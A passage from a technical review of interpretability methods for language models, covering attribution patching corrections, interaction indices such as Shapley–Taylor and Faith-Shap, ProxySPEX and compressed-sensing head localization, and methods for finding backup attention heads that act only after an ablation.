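R is the size of the quadratic correction relative to the first-order estimate. A value well below 1 suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a value near 1 means that curvature could change its size or even its sign. In the example R is 2.5, which clearly signals a problem but understates the actual error, about 28 times the estimate. Both quantities in R are computed at the starting point, so R is a poor guide to a curve that is flat there and steep further on. With a hard ceiling, such as f(x) = min(1, 5x), both are zero at x = 1. Zhang and Wang set R to infinity when the first-order estimate is zero, so their procedure would still flag this component, but only the multi-step correction could improve its score.

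### How much the correction helps, and what it costs

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For attention heads, the one-step version reduced the median error by 72% in Pythia-410M, 75% in GPT-2 small, and 90% in both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. For MLP neurons patched before their activation function, the reduction was 56% to 67%. For neurons patched after it, the reduction was only 2% to 7%, but attribution patching was already accurate to within about 4% to 6%.

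The results were more mixed for the five heads with the largest true effects, which matter most to someone choosing what to remove. The table gives the average error on those heads as a percentage of the range of true effects. The integrated gradients here vary one head at a time.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
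|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too slow |
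| Cost in backward passes | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

Five steps nearly eliminated the error for the name task in several models. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. For factual questions, no method came close to the true effects. Integrated gradients along a single head's path should converge to the exact answer, yet in Pythia-410M their error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. This suggests that some of the measured error comes from something other than curvature along the path.

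GIM had significantly larger errors than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks by this measure, which is unsurprising because GIM estimates joint changes. But its median error over all the heads in Pythia-410M was lower, at 2.6% compared with 4.4%. AtP* reached 2.9% in the same test, but this is weak evidence about AtP* because Zhang and Wang used their own implementation. The GradDrop they describe suppresses gradients where an activation changes region, while the original GradDrop blocks each layer in turn.

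The one-step correction increases the time per prompt from 0.4 to 1.1 seconds for GPT-2 small and from 3.1 to 8.9 seconds for Pythia-2.8B. For models with at least 8 billion parameters, it took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, while Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients for each head of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 GPU-days.

These times depend on computing one Hessian-vector product for all components together and reading each component's correction from it. But component i's part of that product also includes the changes in all the other components, so its correction becomes

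½ dᵢᵀHᵢᵢdᵢ + ½ Σ dᵢᵀHᵢⱼdⱼ, with the sum over all j ≠ i

where Hᵢⱼ contains the second derivatives that involve both i and j. Isolating the first term takes a separate backward pass for each component. Exact activation patching takes only a forward pass for each, which is usually cheaper. The correction is therefore most useful for screening many components at once, and exact patching is the better way to check a shortlist.

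### Screen, flag and fix

Zhang and Wang recommend screening all components with attribution patching, flagging those whose reliability score exceeds a threshold, and correcting only the flagged ones. On the name task in GPT-2 small, correcting the components flagged at a threshold of 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with a reported 28% of the computation. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 7% of components in Pythia-410M, 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% in Gemma-2-2B, but correcting them reduced the median error by only 10%, 24% and 30%, respectively.

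R contains dᵀHd, the quantity that the one-step correction adds, so once R has been computed for every component, every score can be corrected with no extra computation. Flagging components saves work only when the correction requires more computation than R, as the multi-step correction and exact patching do.

R produces many false alarms when used as a warning sign. In a test on heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates with a relative error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. False alarms lead only to some extra patching, whereas a missed component may never reach the shortlist.

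In GPT-2 small, for example, head 11 in layer 4 has a true effect of 0.765 on the name task, which ranks seventh, but attribution patching gave it 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Its reliability score of 1.32 clearly flagged it. The one-step correction raised its attribution score to 0.404 and its rank to 12th, so someone removing the top ten would still have missed it. Patching the head exactly would have given its true effect.

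### Accurate scores can still pick the wrong set

All these corrections to the Taylor estimate aim at the effect of patching one component while the others stay intact. When an editor removes i and j together, the change in the behavior measure is

change from i + change from j + dᵢᵀHᵢⱼdⱼ + remainder

The cross term dᵢᵀHᵢⱼdⱼ appears in neither single effect. Zhang and Wang leave out such cross terms, which is appropriate for ranking individual components. They also prove an error bound for their procedure, but the bound applies to the sum of the single effects, which can differ from D(R).

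For example, let M = a·b + 0.8c, where all three activations are 1 and removal sets them to 0. M is linear in each activation, so attribution patching gives the exact single effects of 1, 1 and 0.8, and every reliability score is 0. Removing the top two components, a and b, reduces M to 0.8, while removing a and c reduces it to 0. Computing one Hessian-vector product for all the components would change the scores of a and b to ½ each, which are their Shapley values, and c would then rank first. That ranking happens to give a better pair to remove, but the scores no longer measure single effects. When components are redundant, the single effects can all truly be zero, as in the earlier example where the behavior can't exceed 1.

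Results on the *MIB* benchmark also suggest that more accurate scores for single components don't necessarily select better sets. One of its measures is the area under a curve that shows how much of the behavior a circuit retains as it grows. On this measure, Zhang and Wang's five-step correction scored higher than EAP-IG in five of six settings. Edin and colleagues report GIM's scores for the same six settings, which are higher than the five-step correction's in five and about the same in the sixth. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen2.5-0.5B, GIM scored 2.47 and the five-step correction 1.33. These results come from separate studies, and they concern which components to keep, not which to remove. GIM is usually less accurate for the most important single heads, but it found better circuits, probably in part because it allows for components that change together.

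## Measuring interactions between components

Even two components can have a joint effect that differs from their separate effects. If they combine as an OR, the behavior appears when either component works, whereas an AND requires both to work.

| Quantity | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior with neither component | 0 | 0 |
| Behavior with one component | 1 | 0 |
| Behavior with both components | 1 | 1 |
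| Shapley value of each component | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Effect of removing one component | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing both components | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

Under OR, whichever component joins first adds 1. Under AND, whichever joins last does. Each component joins first in half of the orders, so all four Shapley values are 1/2. The last row distinguishes the two cases:

I₁₂ = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

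A negative interaction means redundancy and a positive one means synergy. The sign reverses for removal, because D({1, 2}) = LOO₁ + LOO₂ − I₁₂. Removing two redundant components therefore does more damage than the sum of their leave-one-out scores, and removing two synergistic ones does less. An editor has to remove both components of a redundant (OR) pair but only one of a synergistic (AND) pair.

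*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* adds a third case, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes separately. It judges a circuit's completeness by how much damage removing the circuit does. If the circuit contains only one input to an OR or ADDER gate, adding the other input to the circuit increases the damage. With an AND gate, adding the other input changes nothing. Removal tests can therefore expose a missing redundant component but not a missing synergistic one. This is a problem for someone trying to understand the circuit, but not for someone editing the model, because removing one input to an AND gate already makes the other useless.

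### Splitting the behavior into interactions

The Möbius decomposition extends this idea to any number of components. It gives every set S a coefficient, which game theorists also call a Harsanyi dividend:

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), with the sum over all sets T inside S

The coefficient of a pair is what the two components add beyond their separate effects. The coefficient of a trio is what remains of its joint effect after subtracting the coefficients of its members and pairs. The coefficients of all subsets of S sum to v(S). AND has a single nonzero coefficient, +1 for the pair, while OR has +1 for each component and −1 for the pair.

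The familiar scores are sums of these coefficients:

LOOᵢ = Σ a(S), over all sets S that contain i

φᵢ = Σ a(S)/|S|, over all sets S that contain i

D(R) = Σ a(S), over all sets S that share at least one component with R

Removing any member of S eliminates all of a(S), but the Shapley value divides a(S) equally among the members. Summing Shapley values over R therefore miscounts interactions that are partly inside R and partly outside it. Each leave-one-out score includes a(S) in full, so their sum counts an interaction more than once if at least two of its members are in R. These errors can cancel, which is one reason networks with the same Shapley values can respond differently to removal.

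### Three interaction indices

The decomposition has 2ⁿ coefficients, as many as v has values, so it saves nothing unless most of them are negligible. An interaction index of order k instead scores only the sets with up to k members and has to do something with the larger interactions. Most indices average the interaction of a set over different backgrounds. For a pair, with the components in T already working, the interaction is

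δᵢⱼv(T) = v(T∪{i, j}) − v(T∪{i}) − v(T∪{j}) + v(T)

The same alternating sum defines δ_S v(T) for a larger set S. In the formulas below, s and t are the sizes of S and T, and the sums run over all sets T outside S.

The Shapley interaction index is

SII(S) = Σ [t!(n−t−s)! / (n−s+1)!] · δ_S v(T)

For a pair of components i and j, the Shapley interaction index equals the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. For single components, the index equals the ordinary Shapley value. These single-component scores already sum to v(N) − v(∅), so adding the pair scores generally changes the total, and the index violates completeness.

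Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, restored completeness. Sets smaller than k get their Möbius coefficients, and sets of exactly k components get

STI(S) = (k/n) · Σ δ_S v(T) / C(n−1, t)

For a pair, the index adds the components in a random order and measures the pair's interaction when only the components that came before both are present. An extra axiom, interaction distribution, makes the index unique. It prevents interactions among more than k components from contributing to sets smaller than k, so the index assigns them entirely to sets of size k.

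In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) object that this inflates the top-order scores at the expense of lower-order scores. They instead choose the scores that best reproduce v. Let g(S) be the sum of the scores of all sets inside S with at most k members. Faith-Shap requires g to equal v for the empty and the full network and minimizes the weighted squared error on all other sets, with weights proportional to 1/(C(n, s)·s·(n−s)). Among indices defined by such a fit, it is the only one that satisfies the interaction versions of linearity, symmetry, the null player axiom and completeness.

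The indices treat higher orders very differently. Suppose that three components produce a behavior of 1 only when all three work. At order two, the Shapley interaction index gives 1/3 to each component and 1/2 to each pair, a total of 2.5. Shapley–Taylor gives nothing to the components and 1/3 to each pair. Faith-Shap gives −1/6 to each component and 1/2 to each pair. Its negative scores don't mean that the components suppress anything. They are a by-product of fitting a three-way interaction with pairs.

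### Which index predicts removal

An early head A might pass information to two later heads, B and C, either of which can write the answer. The behavior is then 1 if A and at least one of B and C work, and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley interaction, order two | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | – |
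| Shapley–Taylor, order two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | – |
| Faith-Shap, order two | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | – |

The Möbius coefficient of B and C is 0 even though they are complete substitutes, because it measures their interaction with A absent, when neither has any effect. The three indices average over cases with and without A, so they detect the redundancy, but they assign it different sizes. Faith-Shap also gives A the same individual score as B and C, even though A is the only component the behavior cannot occur without.

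An editor starts from the intact network, so the relevant background is everything else. The removal interaction of i and j is

D({i, j}) − D({i}) − D({j}) = −δᵢⱼv(N∖{i, j})

The removal interaction is the Möbius coefficient of D rather than of v. The leave-one-out scores and removal interactions inside R sum to exactly D(R) when R has at most two members. In the next table, the predictions from Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap are g(N) − g(N∖R). The Shapley interaction index can't be used to make such a prediction because its scores for the full network sum to 1.5 instead of 1.

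| Removed | True effect | Summed Shapley values | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap | Removal interactions up to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For small removals, the interactions to measure are those around the intact network. Faith-Shap is a compromise across removals of all sizes, and here it is off by 1/6 on every set except the empty and full sets.

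Any method that stops at pairs can mispredict the effects of removing components that interact in larger groups. If three components can each produce the behavior alone, all leave-one-out scores and pairwise removal interactions are 0, so their sum wrongly predicts that removing all three has no effect. Faith-Shap predicts that effect correctly because it satisfies completeness, but it predicts an effect of −1/6 for removing one component and 1/6 for removing two, though both effects are actually 0. Measuring three-way interactions as well is rarely feasible. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million trios.

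*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measured pairwise interactions around the full input, between input tokens rather than components. The researchers ran the model with both tokens, with each one removed in turn, and with both removed, then combined the four outputs as above. In GPT-2 and BERT, interactions weakened as the two tokens moved further apart or further from the predicted word. The researchers kept only the magnitude of the result, but someone editing a model would also need the sign, because redundancy and synergy call for opposite decisions.

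### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation discussed the OR case long before neural network researchers did. In David Lewis's counterfactual theory, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Suppose that Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the shattering depends on neither rock, which is called overdetermination. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had missed.

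Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has inherited this problem by ablating one component at a time. Each redundant cause looks irrelevant when ablated alone, so the method systematically misses such causes. Mueller points to the many studies that prune networks or distill them into smaller ones with little loss in performance, which suggests that redundancy is common. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will miss those kinds more often.

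Even if a redundant component still has some small effect because networks are continuous, Mueller points out that researchers usually apply a threshold to decide which components count, which removes small effects. But Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push toward the same output, their contributions often add up, and single ablations can then find each of them. Preemption, however, had already been observed in GPT-2 small, where some heads take over after an ablation, a form of self-repair.

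Mueller expects a single ablation to reveal the preempting component but not its backup, which is right if the backup restores only part of the behavior. If the backup restores all of it, v is the same as under OR, so neither single ablation lowers the behavior and the interaction is −1 in both cases. Someone editing the model can therefore infer from the interaction that both components must be removed to eliminate the behavior, but not whether both were active in the intact model. GPT-2 small can still do the name task when any one later MLP block is ablated, but not when all eleven are, and these ablations alone are compatible with either OR or preemption.

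Mueller recommends searching over sets of components, for example greedily, and injecting high activations into components when they are inactive. Like denoising, injection can find redundant causes that ablation misses, but anyone editing the model still has to find every other component that is sufficient to cause the behavior.

### Finding interactions among hundreds of components

Exact indices soon require too much computation as the number of features grows. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) provides a common way to approximate the Shapley-based indices, but *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts its practical limit at about 20 features. Handling more features requires assumptions about which interactions exist.

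*SPEX* (2025), short for Spectral Explainer, assumes that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few features. It represents v by its Fourier coefficients:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ (−1)^|S∩T| · v(S), with the sum over all sets S

F(T) is half the difference between the average behavior over sets that contain an even number of T's members and the average over sets that contain an odd number. SPEX chooses its ablations so that each measurement mixes many coefficients in a known pattern and separates them with decoding methods developed for error-correcting codes. With 100 features, it needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions of up to five features, although there are 75 million sets of five. The method can fail if the coefficients are not sparse.

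ProxySPEX adds the assumption that interactions are hierarchical, so an important trio usually contains important pairs. Butler and colleagues checked this on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When they dropped one member from one of the largest interactions, the remaining set was also among the largest more than 80% of the time.

1. Draw random masks, each of which keeps every feature or component with probability one half, and record the model's output for each mask.
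2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees fitted in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree that asks first whether A is present and then whether B is present can represent an interaction between them.
3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees exactly and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the two tasks.
4. Convert them into Möbius coefficients and use an integer program to choose the best set of a given size.

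The integer program has one 0-or-1 variable for each interaction, which equals 1 only if all the members of that interaction stay in the model. It finds the set of components with the highest or lowest predicted behavior. Because it solves each set size separately, it avoids the limits of a single ranking. Its solution is optimal only for the fitted function, and the search will favor any set whose effect that function exaggerates, so an editor should still ablate the chosen set.

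ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. On input features, it predicted outputs for new masks roughly 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) cautions that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where measuring an interaction changed which words to replace. GPT-4o mini was right only 8% of the time on a modified trolley problem with an obvious correct answer. Shapley-based scores attributed the errors to the word "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found an interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", and replacing all four with synonyms nearly eliminated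 the errors. The researchers call this a synergy, but the words behaved more like substitutes for one another when replaced. If the errors had required all four words, replacing "trolley" alone would have removed them.

Random half-masks make redundancy between pairs of components easy to detect, but redundancy in larger groups is harder to detect. If any one of ten components can sustain a behavior, only about one mask in 1,024 removes all ten, or about five masks in 5,000. The behavior is therefore almost constant across masks, which leaves little variation to fit.

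### Interactions between attention heads

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured the model's accuracy on 231 multiple-choice questions about US history, using 120 to fit the scores and 111 for testing. They studied three groups of 96 heads, each group spanning three layers. For each group, they measured accuracy with 5,000 random subsets of heads, setting the other heads to zero and scaling up the heads they kept in each layer to compensate. This took about two and a half hours per group on one H100 GPU.

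They then used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep to preserve accuracy, and compared it with LASSO, fitted to the same ablations, and with the best of 5,000 random subsets of the required size. ProxySPEX beat both in every setting, with accuracies of roughly 70% to 90%. The table gives the reported gains in test accuracy and each kind of effect's share of the fitted model's spectral energy, which is the sum of its squared Fourier coefficients.

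| Layers | Gain, 50% of heads kept | Gain, 66% kept | Gain, 83% kept | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 11% | 2% | 4% | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 6% | 1% | 5% | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 1% | 3% | 3% | 51% | 39% | 10% |

Each test question accounts for 0.9 percentage points, so all but one of the gains amount to about seven questions or fewer. The gains are persuasive more for their consistency than their size. Interactions grew stronger with depth, but the largest gain came from the early layers. The energy share is therefore a poor predictor of where modeling interactions will improve the choice of heads.

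Single-head scores can also fail to predict the effect of removing heads together even when the linear share is high. Under both AND and OR, the three coefficients that describe changes in the behavior all have size 1/4, so single components account for two thirds of the energy, the same share as in layers 14–16. But under OR the leave-one-out scores are both 0, even though removing both components changes the behavior, and under AND the scores sum to twice the joint effect.

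Some of the measured interaction may also come from the setup. Scaling up the remaining heads makes each head's contribution depend on how many others in its layer are present. The thresholds in accuracy also create interactions, even if the heads' contributions to the logits are exactly additive. Neither effect obviously explains why interactions within a layer increase with depth.

### When single-head scores are enough

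*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* gets good results while treating interactions between heads as noise. It assumes that only a few heads matter for a task and that their effects roughly add up. It ablates random sets of heads across the whole model, with each head ablated about equally often, and fits a LASSO regression to the resulting accuracies.

The study compared this method with greedy search and with one-shot search, which takes the five heads with the highest leave-one-out scores. The table shows how many percentage points of task accuracy Llama-3.1-8B lost when each method's five heads were removed.

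| Task | Greedy search (5,120 evaluations) | One-shot search (1,024 evaluations) | Balanced compressed sensing (evaluations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 (100) |
| Writing code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 (200) |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (200) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 (100) |

Re-scoring helped on every task, which happens only if heads interact or the first scores were noisy. For swearing, re-scoring beat leave-one-out scores by 28 points, but compressed sensing nearly closed that gap without modeling any interaction, so a better first-order score was enough. Like COAR, compressed sensing scores heads using networks in which other heads are also missing, so a redundant head can still earn a high score. For rhyming, both first-order methods fell well short of re-scoring.

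A direct comparison between compressed sensing and ProxySPEX used the math problems and again removed five heads. Removing the heads ProxySPEX selected after 500 evaluations lowered accuracy by 41.9 points, and removing those compressed sensing selected after 300 lowered it by 41.1 points. On a second arithmetic test, accuracy fell by 61.2 points with either method.

The two methods ran under unequal conditions. ProxySPEX had 500 evaluations, compared with the 5,000 that Butler and colleagues used for each group of layers, which limits its ability to learn interactions. It also searched only the 96 heads in layers 14 to 16, while compressed sensing searched all 1,024. The narrow range excluded useful heads elsewhere, but it made the search easier because the two heads that account for most of the math ability are in layers 15 and 16. In other runs with 300 evaluations, compressed sensing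 averaged a loss of 52.4 points, so one run of each method can't show which is better. The result does show that finding a few dominant heads may not require measuring interactions.

An older paper, *Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2022), supports the same conclusion. Held and Yang removed the heads with negative Shapley values from XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads. On a test of logical inference in 15 languages, removing four to nine heads raised accuracy in every language, for example from 84.1% to 85.1% in English. When estimating the Shapley values, they stopped removing heads in each sampled order once fewer than half remained, which kept the scores close to the effect of removing a few heads from the full model.

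First-order scores have succeeded when only a handful of heads were removed, whereas Butler and colleagues removed up to 48 of 96. Interactions too small to matter when a few heads are removed can dominate the effect of removing many, because five heads form 10 pairs and 48 heads form 1,128. If each pairwise interaction is at most ε and interactions among three or more heads are negligible, the sum of leave-one-out scores can be wrong by up to 10ε for five heads and up to 1,128ε for 48.

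### Checking in advance whether interactions matter

An editor can test whether interactions matter before choosing which components to remove. For a shortlist of 20 components, ablating each component and each pair takes 210 ablations and measures every pairwise interaction. To remove k components, the editor can add up the k(k−1)/2 largest absolute values of these interactions and call the total e. If there are no interactions among three or more components, the summed leave-one-out scores are off by at most e for any set of k. The editor can then ignore the interactions if the kth highest score exceeds the next by more than 2e.

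Ablating the whole shortlist at once checks for interactions among three or more components with one extra ablation. If there are none, the leave-one-out scores and pairwise terms together should predict the joint effect. The leave-one-out scores alone are not enough for this check, because pairwise interactions can cancel out. For example, a shortlist with one OR pair and one AND pair has leave-one-out scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1, and removing all four components lowers the behavior by 2, the sum of those scores, even though neither pair is additive.

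For larger sets, the editor can ablate random sets of about the planned size, fit one model with interactions and one without, and compare their predictions on new sets. If including interactions doesn't improve the predictions, the linear scores are probably adequate for typical sets of that size. A clear gap between greedy and one-shot search on the real behavior also suggests that interactions matter.

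## Finding backup components that act only after a removal

A component that contributes nothing until another is removed has a score near zero in the intact network, so it rarely makes the shortlist of components whose interactions an editor measures. Such backups are one source of self-repair, in which other components offset the loss from an ablation and preserve part of the behavior. The best-documented example comes from the name task in GPT-2 small.

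### Name movers and their backups

In this task, the model should complete a sentence with the name that has occurred only once ("Mary") and not the one that has occurred twice ("John"). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues traced this ability to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Its main path has three steps:

1. Early heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it turns the attention of later heads away from "John".
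3. Three name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. They are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9.

Two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the same name as the name movers but lower its logit. Eight backup name movers contribute little on these prompts, but they copy the name when researchers knock out the name movers.

Gong and colleagues set both groups to zero, on prompts where the logit difference averaged 2.57.

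| Heads removed | Sum of their single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the single effects predict the joint effect fairly well. But removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times the damage that the single effects predict, and 0.72 of the 1.30 appears only when heads from both groups are missing. Someone who tested only the name movers would miss this and conclude that they barely matter and hardly interact. With all eleven heads removed, about half of the logit difference remains, and the model still ranks the right name above the wrong one on 71% of prompts.

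Gong and colleagues also measured each head's direct contribution, which is what its output adds to the logit difference without passing through later components.

| Heads | Direct contribution in the intact model | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups gain 1.11, but the other heads gain slightly more, 1.17. Those other heads include the negative name movers, so part of the repair may come from heads that stop opposing the right name.

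### Earlier studies of self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses a toy model to distinguish erasure from true self-repair. An early component contributes x to the output, and a later one reads x and adds another term. In erasure, the later component always adds −x, so the output is zero whether or not the early component works. In true self-repair, the later component adds nothing until something disturbs x, and then supplies the missing amount. In both cases, ablating the early component does not change the output.

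*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) examines self-repair on ordinary text instead of a single task. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

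They identified two mechanisms that involve no backup. The final normalization amplifies whatever remains when a removal makes the residual stream smaller. By their rough estimate, this offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution. The other mechanism, anti-erasure, resembles the toy model's erasure. If one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the earlier component also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few MLP neurons accounted for much of the anti-erasure on any given token, but the neurons involved varied between prompts.

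Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. They also saw the backup name movers copy names in more general text, so "backup" describes what these components do on this task, not a fixed function.

### Conditional co-ablation

To find backups, Gong and colleagues compare each component's effect before and after a removal. Let z(M) be the model's logits after ablating the set M, let R be the set already removed, and let u be a candidate outside R. Then

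e(u) = z(∅) − z({u})

e(u | R) = z(R) − z(R∪{u})

growth(u | R) = ‖e(u | R)‖² − ‖e(u)‖²

The squared size ‖·‖² is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. An equal shift in all logits does not affect it, because such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged. Growth is high for a dormant backup and zero for a component that matters equally before and after the removal, however important that component is.

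Conditional co-ablation (CoAx) needs two runs per candidate and no gradients. Scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

Two propositions explain why the comparison helps. The first is the earlier result that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in the intact model. Suppose the output is

q + (1 − q)·b

where q is 1 while the main component works and 0 after its removal. The backup b and an irrelevant component n both have activation 1. In the intact model, ablating either one changes nothing, and the gradient is zero for both, because b's gradient is 1 − q. Any score that depends only on these quantities must treat them alike. After the main component is gone, ablating b lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating n still changes nothing.

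The second proposition identifies what the change in effect measures. If I(T) is the interaction among the components in T, from the Möbius decomposition of the removal effects, then

e(u | R) − e(u) = Σ I(Q∪{u}), over all nonempty sets Q inside R

The joint effect of R∪{u} is the sum of all interactions inside that set. Subtracting the effect of R leaves the interactions that include u, and also subtracting e(u) leaves only those between u and members of R. If R contains three name movers, each candidate's comparison adds up seven interactions: three pairs, three trios and one group of four. The method measures only their sum, so interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

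The sum also omits interactions between candidates. Suppose A, B and C can each produce a behavior alone. After A is removed, ablating either B or C changes nothing because the other still produces the behavior. Both have zero growth, although each is a perfect backup. CoAx works in GPT-2 small because each backup supplies only part of the missing signal.

### How well growth identifies backups

Gong and colleagues scored the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked how highly the eight documented backups ranked. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the rest.

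| Score | Probability |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP* in the intact model, the best of the attribution scores tested there | 0.665 |
| Co-activation with the name movers in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Effect after the removal only | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (CoAx) | 0.941 |
| Growth in the AtP* score | 0.938 |

Most of CoAx's improvement over the attribution scores comes from comparing each head's effect before and after the removal. The gradient-based version does nearly as well as CoAx, so someone editing a large model could use it for screening. The documented backups rank high on average, but the top of CoAx's list is still unreliable. Only four of its top eight heads were documented backups, and only about six of its top 20. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them put all eight documented backups in the top 20, but the ratio is unstable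 when the effect before the removal is close to zero.

Co-activation measures how closely the size of a head's output varies with the size of the name movers' outputs. Like CoAx, it requires knowing which heads are the name movers, but it ranks the backups almost as well as CoAx without removing anything. But when each method's top eight heads were ablated along with the name movers, CoAx's heads more closely reproduced the effect of ablating the documented backups.

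The result depends on removing the right heads. The researchers searched 5,000 random triples of heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, change in the output and depth in the network. Removing these gave an average of only 0.40, so the ranking doesn't just reflect how much a removal disturbs the model. Removing just one name mover gave 0.94, so the result doesn't require removing all of them. Holding the normalization fixed raised the result to 0.98, which rules out rescaling as the source of the signal.

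A head identified as a backup may not repair anything. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze CoAx's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads couldn't respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze random heads.

They also tested whether the new heads complete the circuit. If a circuit is complete, removing the name movers should reduce its performance as much as it reduces the full model's. Incompleteness is the gap between the two reductions. Adding CoAx's top eight heads lowered incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads resulted in 0.50. Adding heads chosen by their effect after the removal lowered it further, to 0.18, although few of them were documented backups. Low incompleteness is therefore weak evidence that a set contains the right heads.

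The evidence from other settings is weaker. Growth correlated positively with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four groups of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues then tested eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters. They removed four induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, along with ten more heads. Choosing the ten by CoAx did more damage than choosing them at random in every model, by an average factor of 6.7, or about 3.6 without the most extreme model. But choosing them by AtP* scores from the intact models gave an average factor of 6.9. So far, CoAx has clearly outperformed intact-model attribution scores only on one circuit in GPT-2 small.

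### Counterweights that a removal releases

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent backups are counterweights. On their account, these components already oppose the main component in the intact model, and ablation reduces that opposition in proportion to how much of the main signal it removes.

To test this, they vary the strength of the removal. Each prompt has a partner with the opposite answer. If the main component's activation is a on the prompt and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, a dose λ sets it to

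a(λ) = m + (λ/2)·(a − a′)

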